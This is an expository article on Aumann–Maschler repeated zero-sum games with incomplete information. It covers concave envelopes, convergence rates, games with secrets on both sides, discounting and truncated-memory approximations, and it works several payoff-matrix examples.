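In the basic model, chance draws one of several payoff matrices of the same size, with known probabilities, and only player 1 learns which one. The players then play this matrix n times. In each round, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column simultaneously, and then both see the two choices. The payoff of the whole game is the average payoff per round.

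### One secret and a few rounds

Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives an example with two matrices, a and b.

| | a: Left | a: Right | b: Left | b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let both matrices be equally likely. In a single round, player 1 plays Top after a and Bottom after b. Whichever column player 2 chooses, player 1 then receives 1 in one of the two cases, so the value is 1/2.

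With two rounds, let s be the probability that player 1 starts with the row that can pay, Top after a or Bottom after b. The first round is worth s/2 against either column. If player 2 sees Top, the probability of a becomes s, and if player 2 sees Bottom, the probability of b becomes s. The last round is therefore worth the smaller of s and 1 − s. For s of at least 1/2, the total is

s/2 + (1 − s) = 1 − s/2,

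which is highest at s = 1/2. Player 1 should ignore the secret in the first round and use it only in the second. The total is 3/4, or 3/8 per round.

Longer games have the same recursion, with player 2's belief about the matrix as the state. With three rounds, any s between 1/2 and 2/3 is optimal at the start. With four rounds, only s = 4/7 is optimal, so player 1 reveals a little information early. The table compares the optimal payoff per round with the payoffs from two simpler plans.

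| Rounds | Use the secret at once | Hide it until the last round | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 5/16 | 9/28 |

If player 1 never used the secret, the players would in effect play the average of the two matrices in every round. If a has probability p, this average matrix has p at the top left, 1 − p at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Its value is p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when p = 1/2. As the number of rounds grows, the repeated game's value per round falls towards p(1 − p).

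### Revealing nothing, something or everything

In other games, player 1 should reveal the secret. Let u(p) be the value of the average matrix when player 2's belief is p. The concave envelope of u, written cav u, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Aumann and Maschler proved that the value per round, v_n(p), converges to cav u(p) as n grows.

| Matrix a | Matrix b | u(p) | u(1/2) | cav u(1/2) | Player 1 in a long game |
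|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at top left | 1 at bottom right | p(1 − p) | 1/4 | 1/4 | reveals almost nothing |
| −1 at bottom right | −1 at top left | −p(1 − p) | −1/4 | 0 | reveals everything |
| rows (4, 0, 2) and (4, 0, −2) | rows (0, 4, −2) and (0, 4, 2) | smallest of 4p, 4 − 4p and \|4p − 2\| | 0 | 1 | reveals part |

In the second game, player 1 avoids every loss by playing Top after a and Bottom after b, even though player 2 learns the matrix.

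In the third game, u is 0 at p = 1/2 but 1 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4. Player 1 therefore wants player 2 to hold one of these last two beliefs, and can achieve this by picking Top with probability 3/4 after a and 1/4 after b, then repeating the chosen row in every round. After seeing Top, player 2 assigns probability 3/4 to a. The average matrix for this belief has top row (3, 1, 1), so player 1 gets at least 1. By symmetry, the same holds after Bottom.

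This works for any set of target beliefs whose average is p. Suppose player 1 wants player 2 to hold the belief p_s with probability λ_s. If the matrix is k, player 1 sends signal s, by the choice of rows, with probability

λ_s · p_s(k) / p(k).

By Bayes' rule, player 2's belief after the signal is p_s. Player 1 then ignores the secret for the rest of the game and gets u(p_s) per round. With the best such plan, player 1 gets cav u(p), the highest weighted average of u over beliefs that average to p.

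### Why player 1 cannot do better for long

Renault proves the other half by letting player 2 respond to a known strategy of player 1. This is valid because the n-round game is finite, so its value equals its maxmin value.

Since player 2 knows player 1's strategy, player 2 can update the belief after every round. Let p_t be the belief after t rounds, and let player 2 play the next round with an optimal strategy for the average matrix at p_t. If player 1's choice of row did not depend on the secret, this would hold the expected payoff to u(p_t). If it does depend on it, player 1 can gain more, but at most M times the average difference between the row probabilities for the actual matrix and the overall row probabilities, where M is the largest payoff in absolute value. By Bayes' rule, that difference equals the expected change in the belief, added up over the matrices. Hence

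payoff in round t + 1 ≤ u(p_t) + M · (expected change in belief during the round).

It remains to add up the rounds. The expected value of tomorrow's belief is always today's belief, so the average of u(p_t) is at most cav u(p). For the changes, consider the probability of one matrix k. Its changes in different rounds are uncorrelated, and it always stays between 0 and 1, so the expected squares of all its changes add up to at most p(k)(1 − p(k)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected absolute changes over n rounds add up to at most √n · √(p(k)(1 − p(k))). Dividing by n gives

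cav u(p) ≤ v_n(p) ≤ cav u(p) + (M/√n) · Σ √(p(k)(1 − p(k))),

where the sum runs over the matrices. In the first example at even odds, M = 1 and the sum is 1, so the value per round lies between 1/4 and 1/4 + 1/√n.

### How fast the advantage shrinks

For that example, the bound is too pessimistic. There u(p) = p(1 − p), so every change in the belief lowers the expected value of u in all later rounds. A change of size d with m rounds still to come gains at most 2d and costs m · d², a net gain of at most 1/m. The last round adds at most 1. The total advantage over 1/4 per round is therefore at most

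1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which grows only like the logarithm of n. For 10,000 rounds, the value is at most 0.0011 above 1/4, compared with 0.01 from the general bound.

In other games, the order 1/√n is correct, as Shmuel Zamir proved in *On the relation between finitely and infinitely repeated games with incomplete information* (1971). He also found games with errors of order (log n)/n and 1/n. A standard slow example has these matrices:

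| | a: Left | a: Right | b: Left | b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Here u(p) is 0 for every p, so revealing information does not reduce player 1's later payoffs. At even odds, suppose player 1 plays Top with probability 1/2 + d after a and 1/2 − d after b. This earns d against either column, and it moves player 2's belief up or down by d with equal probability. Player 1 can repeat this from the new belief, with adjusted probabilities, until the belief reaches 0 or 1.

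Suppose n is a square number and player 1 moves the belief in steps of d = 1/(4√n). By Kolmogorov's inequality, the belief reaches 0 or 1 within n rounds with probability at most 1/4. Player 1 therefore earns at least 3/(16√n) per round on average, while the long-run value is 0.

Many small random steps add up to a nearly normal distribution, and the normal distribution does appear in the exact answer. Mertens and Zamir (1995), in *Incomplete Information Games and the Normal Distribution*, show for two matrices of size two by two that

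v_n(p) = cav u(p) + K(p) · φ(p)/√n + smaller terms.

Here φ(p) is a suitably scaled normal density at the point below which a fraction p of the distribution lies, and K(p) is either 0 or the absolute value of a linear function of p.

More matrices can make the error larger. *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games* (2012) constructs games with d matrices and bounded payoffs in which the error is at least a constant times √(log d)/√n. By contrast, *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) studies games with a long-run value of 0 in which the total advantage over all n rounds stays bounded. For a long time, every known game of this type had a total advantage that grew like √n.

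### Playing without a last round

In the n-round game, both players can tailor their strategies to n. In the unlimited game, which has no fixed last round, a strategy has to work in all sufficiently long games. Player 1 can guarantee a number w if, for every ε > 0, some strategy earns player 1 at least w − ε per round on average in every sufficiently long game, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can guarantee w if, for every ε > 0, some strategy holds player 1 to at most w + ε per round on average in every sufficiently long game, whatever player 1 does. If both can guarantee the same number, it is the value of the unlimited game.

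When only one player has private information, this value exists and equals cav u(p). Player 1's signalling strategy doesn't depend on n, so it still guarantees cav u(p). Player 2 can no longer be assumed to know player 1's strategy, but can divide the play into blocks of n rounds and start an optimal n-round strategy afresh in each. This holds player 1 to at most v_n(p) per round on average, which is as close to cav u(p) as desired when n is large enough.

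Player 2 also has a strategy that does not use blocks, based on a theorem by David Blackwell about games with several payoffs at once. In the first example at even odds, player 2 keeps two running averages, the payoff per round so far if the matrix is a and the payoff if it is b. The aim is to push both down to 1/4. Let e_a and e_b be the amounts by which they exceed 1/4, or 0 if they do not. Whenever at least one is positive, player 2 plays Left with probability

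e_b / (e_a + e_b).

If the average payoffs are 0.30 in a and 0.26 in b, they exceed 1/4 by e_a = 0.05 and e_b = 0.01. Player 2 then plays Left with probability e_b/(e_a + e_b) = 1/6, which is low because Left is the column that gives a payoff in a, where the excess is larger. Weighting the next round's payoffs in a and b by e_a and e_b gives an expected total of e_a · e_b/(e_a + e_b), whichever row player 1 chooses. This is never more than (e_a + e_b)/4, the weighted total if both payoffs were 1/4, so the excess tends to shrink. The expected excess after n rounds is at most 2/√n. During play, player 2 does not need to know player 1's strategy or hold a belief about the matrix. Elon Kohlberg showed in 1975 that strategies of this type are optimal in general.

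Nowik and Zamir, in *The game for the speed of convergence in repeated games*, point out that player 1 can keep the average payoff at or above the long-run value throughout, so the players are competing over how quickly the average comes down to that value.

### Secrets on both sides

Now let chance draw two independent secrets. Player 1 learns the first, which is a with probability p and a′ otherwise. Player 2 learns the second, which is b with probability q and b′ otherwise. Together they determine the matrix. Let u(p, q) be the value of the average matrix, which the players face if neither uses their secret. Let cav_p be the concave envelope in p, and let vex_q be the convex envelope in q, the largest convex function that is nowhere above the given one. Aumann and Maschler, with Richard Stearns, proved that in the unlimited game

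maxmin value = cav_p vex_q u(p, q) and minmax value = vex_q cav_p u(p, q).

The game has a value only if these two numbers are equal, and they differ in an example that Renault takes from Jean-François Mertens and Zamir.

| Secrets | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Bottom | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| a, b′ | Top | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
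| | Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a′, b | Top | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| | Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a′, b′ | Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Bottom | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Averaging over the secrets, the top row becomes (p − q) times (1, −1, 1, −1), and the bottom row becomes (1 − p − q) times (1, −1, −1, 1). The four columns contain every combination of signs, so player 2 can always pick one in which neither row is positive. Player 1 then chooses the row with the smaller loss, and

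u(p, q) = −min(|p − q|, |1 − p − q|).

Player 1 therefore wants p to equal q or 1 − q, and player 2 wants q to be far from both p and 1 − p. Both beliefs start at 1/2, and each player controls one of them by revealing information.

Suppose that player 1 commits first and player 2 waits to see where p settles.

| Player 1 reveals | p becomes | Player 2's best reply | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
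| nothing | 1/2 | reveal everything, so that q is 0 or 1 | −1/2 |
| part | 1/4 or 3/4 | reveal nothing, so that q stays at 1/2 | −1/4 |
| everything | 0 or 1 | reveal nothing | −1/2 |

Player 1 can guarantee at most −1/4, which is the maxmin value. If player 2 commits first, player 1 waits until q settles and then moves p to q or to 1 − q, each with probability 1/2, for a payoff of 0. The minmax value is therefore 0, and the duality gap is 1/4.

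A player can wait like this without losing anything in the long run. The expected squares of the changes in p add up to at most p(1 − p), however long the game lasts, so for any strategy of player 1, p hardly changes after some round N. Sorin describes how player 2 exploits this by ignoring the secret until round N, learning almost everything that player 1's strategy will ever reveal, and only then using the secret. The first N rounds have no effect on the long-run average. Player 1 can do the same to player 2, so the player who commits first is at a disadvantage.

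### Long games with a known end

Every n-round version of this game has a value, by the 1928 theorem. For a single round it is −1/2, whatever row player 1 chooses. In 1971 Mertens and Zamir proved that for all games of this type, v_n(p, q) converges to a limit f(p, q), and that f is the only continuous solution of two equations:

f = vex_q max(u, f) and f = cav_p min(u, f).

The equations determine which player reveals information. Where f is below u, player 2 gains by revealing some information, and f is locally linear in q. Where f is above u, player 1 gains by revealing some, and f is locally linear in p.

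For the example, let P = |p − 1/2| and Q = |q − 1/2|, so that u = −|P − Q|. The solution is:

| Where | f |
|---|---|
| P ≤ 1/8 and Q ≤ 1/4 | −1/8 |
| P ≥ 1/8 and Q ≤ √(P/2) | −P + (√(8P) − 1) · Q |
| Q ≥ 1/4 and P ≤ 2Q² | 2Q² − Q |

At even odds, P and Q are both 0, so the limit is −1/8, halfway between the maxmin and minmax values of the unlimited game. We can check that this satisfies both equations. For the first equation, along P = 0, u is −Q, which is larger than f up to Q = 1/8 and smaller after that. The convex envelope of the larger of the two functions is −1/8 at Q = 0. For the second equation, along Q = 0, f is −1/8 up to P = 1/8 and −P beyond. It is nowhere above u and is concave, so it equals its own concave envelope.

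In the solution, the players also alternate. At even odds, u is 0 and f is −1/8, so player 2 moves first and shifts q to 3/8 or 5/8, which lowers u to −1/8. Player 1 could bring u back to 0 by moving p to 3/8 or 5/8. Player 2 would then move q to 1/4 or 3/4, which would lower u to −1/8 again. Neither player can keep waiting for the other, because the game has a last round.

*Incomplete Information Games with Transcendental Values* shows that the limit can be transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, even if all payoffs and probabilities are rational. In Shapley's stochastic games, where both players see the state, rational payoffs and probabilities always give an algebraic limit.

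Convergence also holds if each secret changes over time according to its own Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) proves this and characterizes the limit with similar equations. In a more general class of repeated games, v_n can fail to converge, and *Zero-sum repeated games* (2013) gives counterexamples.

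### Discounting

We can give later rounds less weight instead of ending the game. With a discount rate λ between 0 and 1, round t has weight λ(1 − λ)^(t−1), and the weights add up to 1. The longer a player holds back a secret, the less weight remains on the rounds in which they can use it. If λ is 0.01, the first 100 rounds carry 63% of the total weight.

A discounted game always has a value, even with secrets on both sides. As in Shapley's games with a chance of stopping, cutting the game off after round t changes little, here at most M(1 − λ)^t in any expected payoff. The shortened game is finite and has a value, so the duality gap of the discounted game is at most

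2M(1 − λ)^t

for every t, and so it is zero.

As λ approaches 0, the discounted values converge to the same f as the n-round values. In the example, the limit is again −1/8, although the unlimited game with average payoffs has no value. *An Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Repeated Games* gives general conditions for both limits to exist and be equal. With only one secret, the earlier proof also works with discounting if we replace 1/√n in the bound with √(λ/(2 − λ)).

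The game may have no value under other ways of evaluating infinite play, even if only player 1 has private information. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) studies payoffs that do not change when finitely many rounds change, a class that includes the long-run average. For these payoffs, the maxmin value is still a concave envelope, but the minmax value can be higher.

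### Truncated memory

Ending a discounted game after a fixed number of rounds makes it finite, but it can still be very large because the players' histories grow with every round. Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, instead limit the players' memory to the last ℓ pieces of common information and the last ℓ pieces of private information. This turns the game into a stochastic game with finitely many states and actions.

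Any Nash equilibrium of the truncated game is an ε-equilibrium of the original game, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by deviating, even by using the full history. As ℓ grows, ε goes to zero. In a zero-sum game, the payoff of an ε-equilibrium is within ε of the value, so the truncated game also approximates the value.

The result requires that the influence of old information on beliefs fade with time, and that the belief based on common information not depend on the players' strategies. Aumann and Maschler's model generally violates both assumptions. The matrix never changes, so a signal from the first round can stay informative forever, and player 2 can interpret player 1's choice of row only by knowing player 1's strategy.

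When only one player has private information, player 2 can still hold player 1 close to the value with limited memory. The block strategy requires player 2 to remember at most the last n − 1 rounds and the current position in the block. In the first example, where the value is 1/4, blocks of four rounds hold player 1 to 9/28 per round, and blocks of 10,000 rounds to at most 0.2511.
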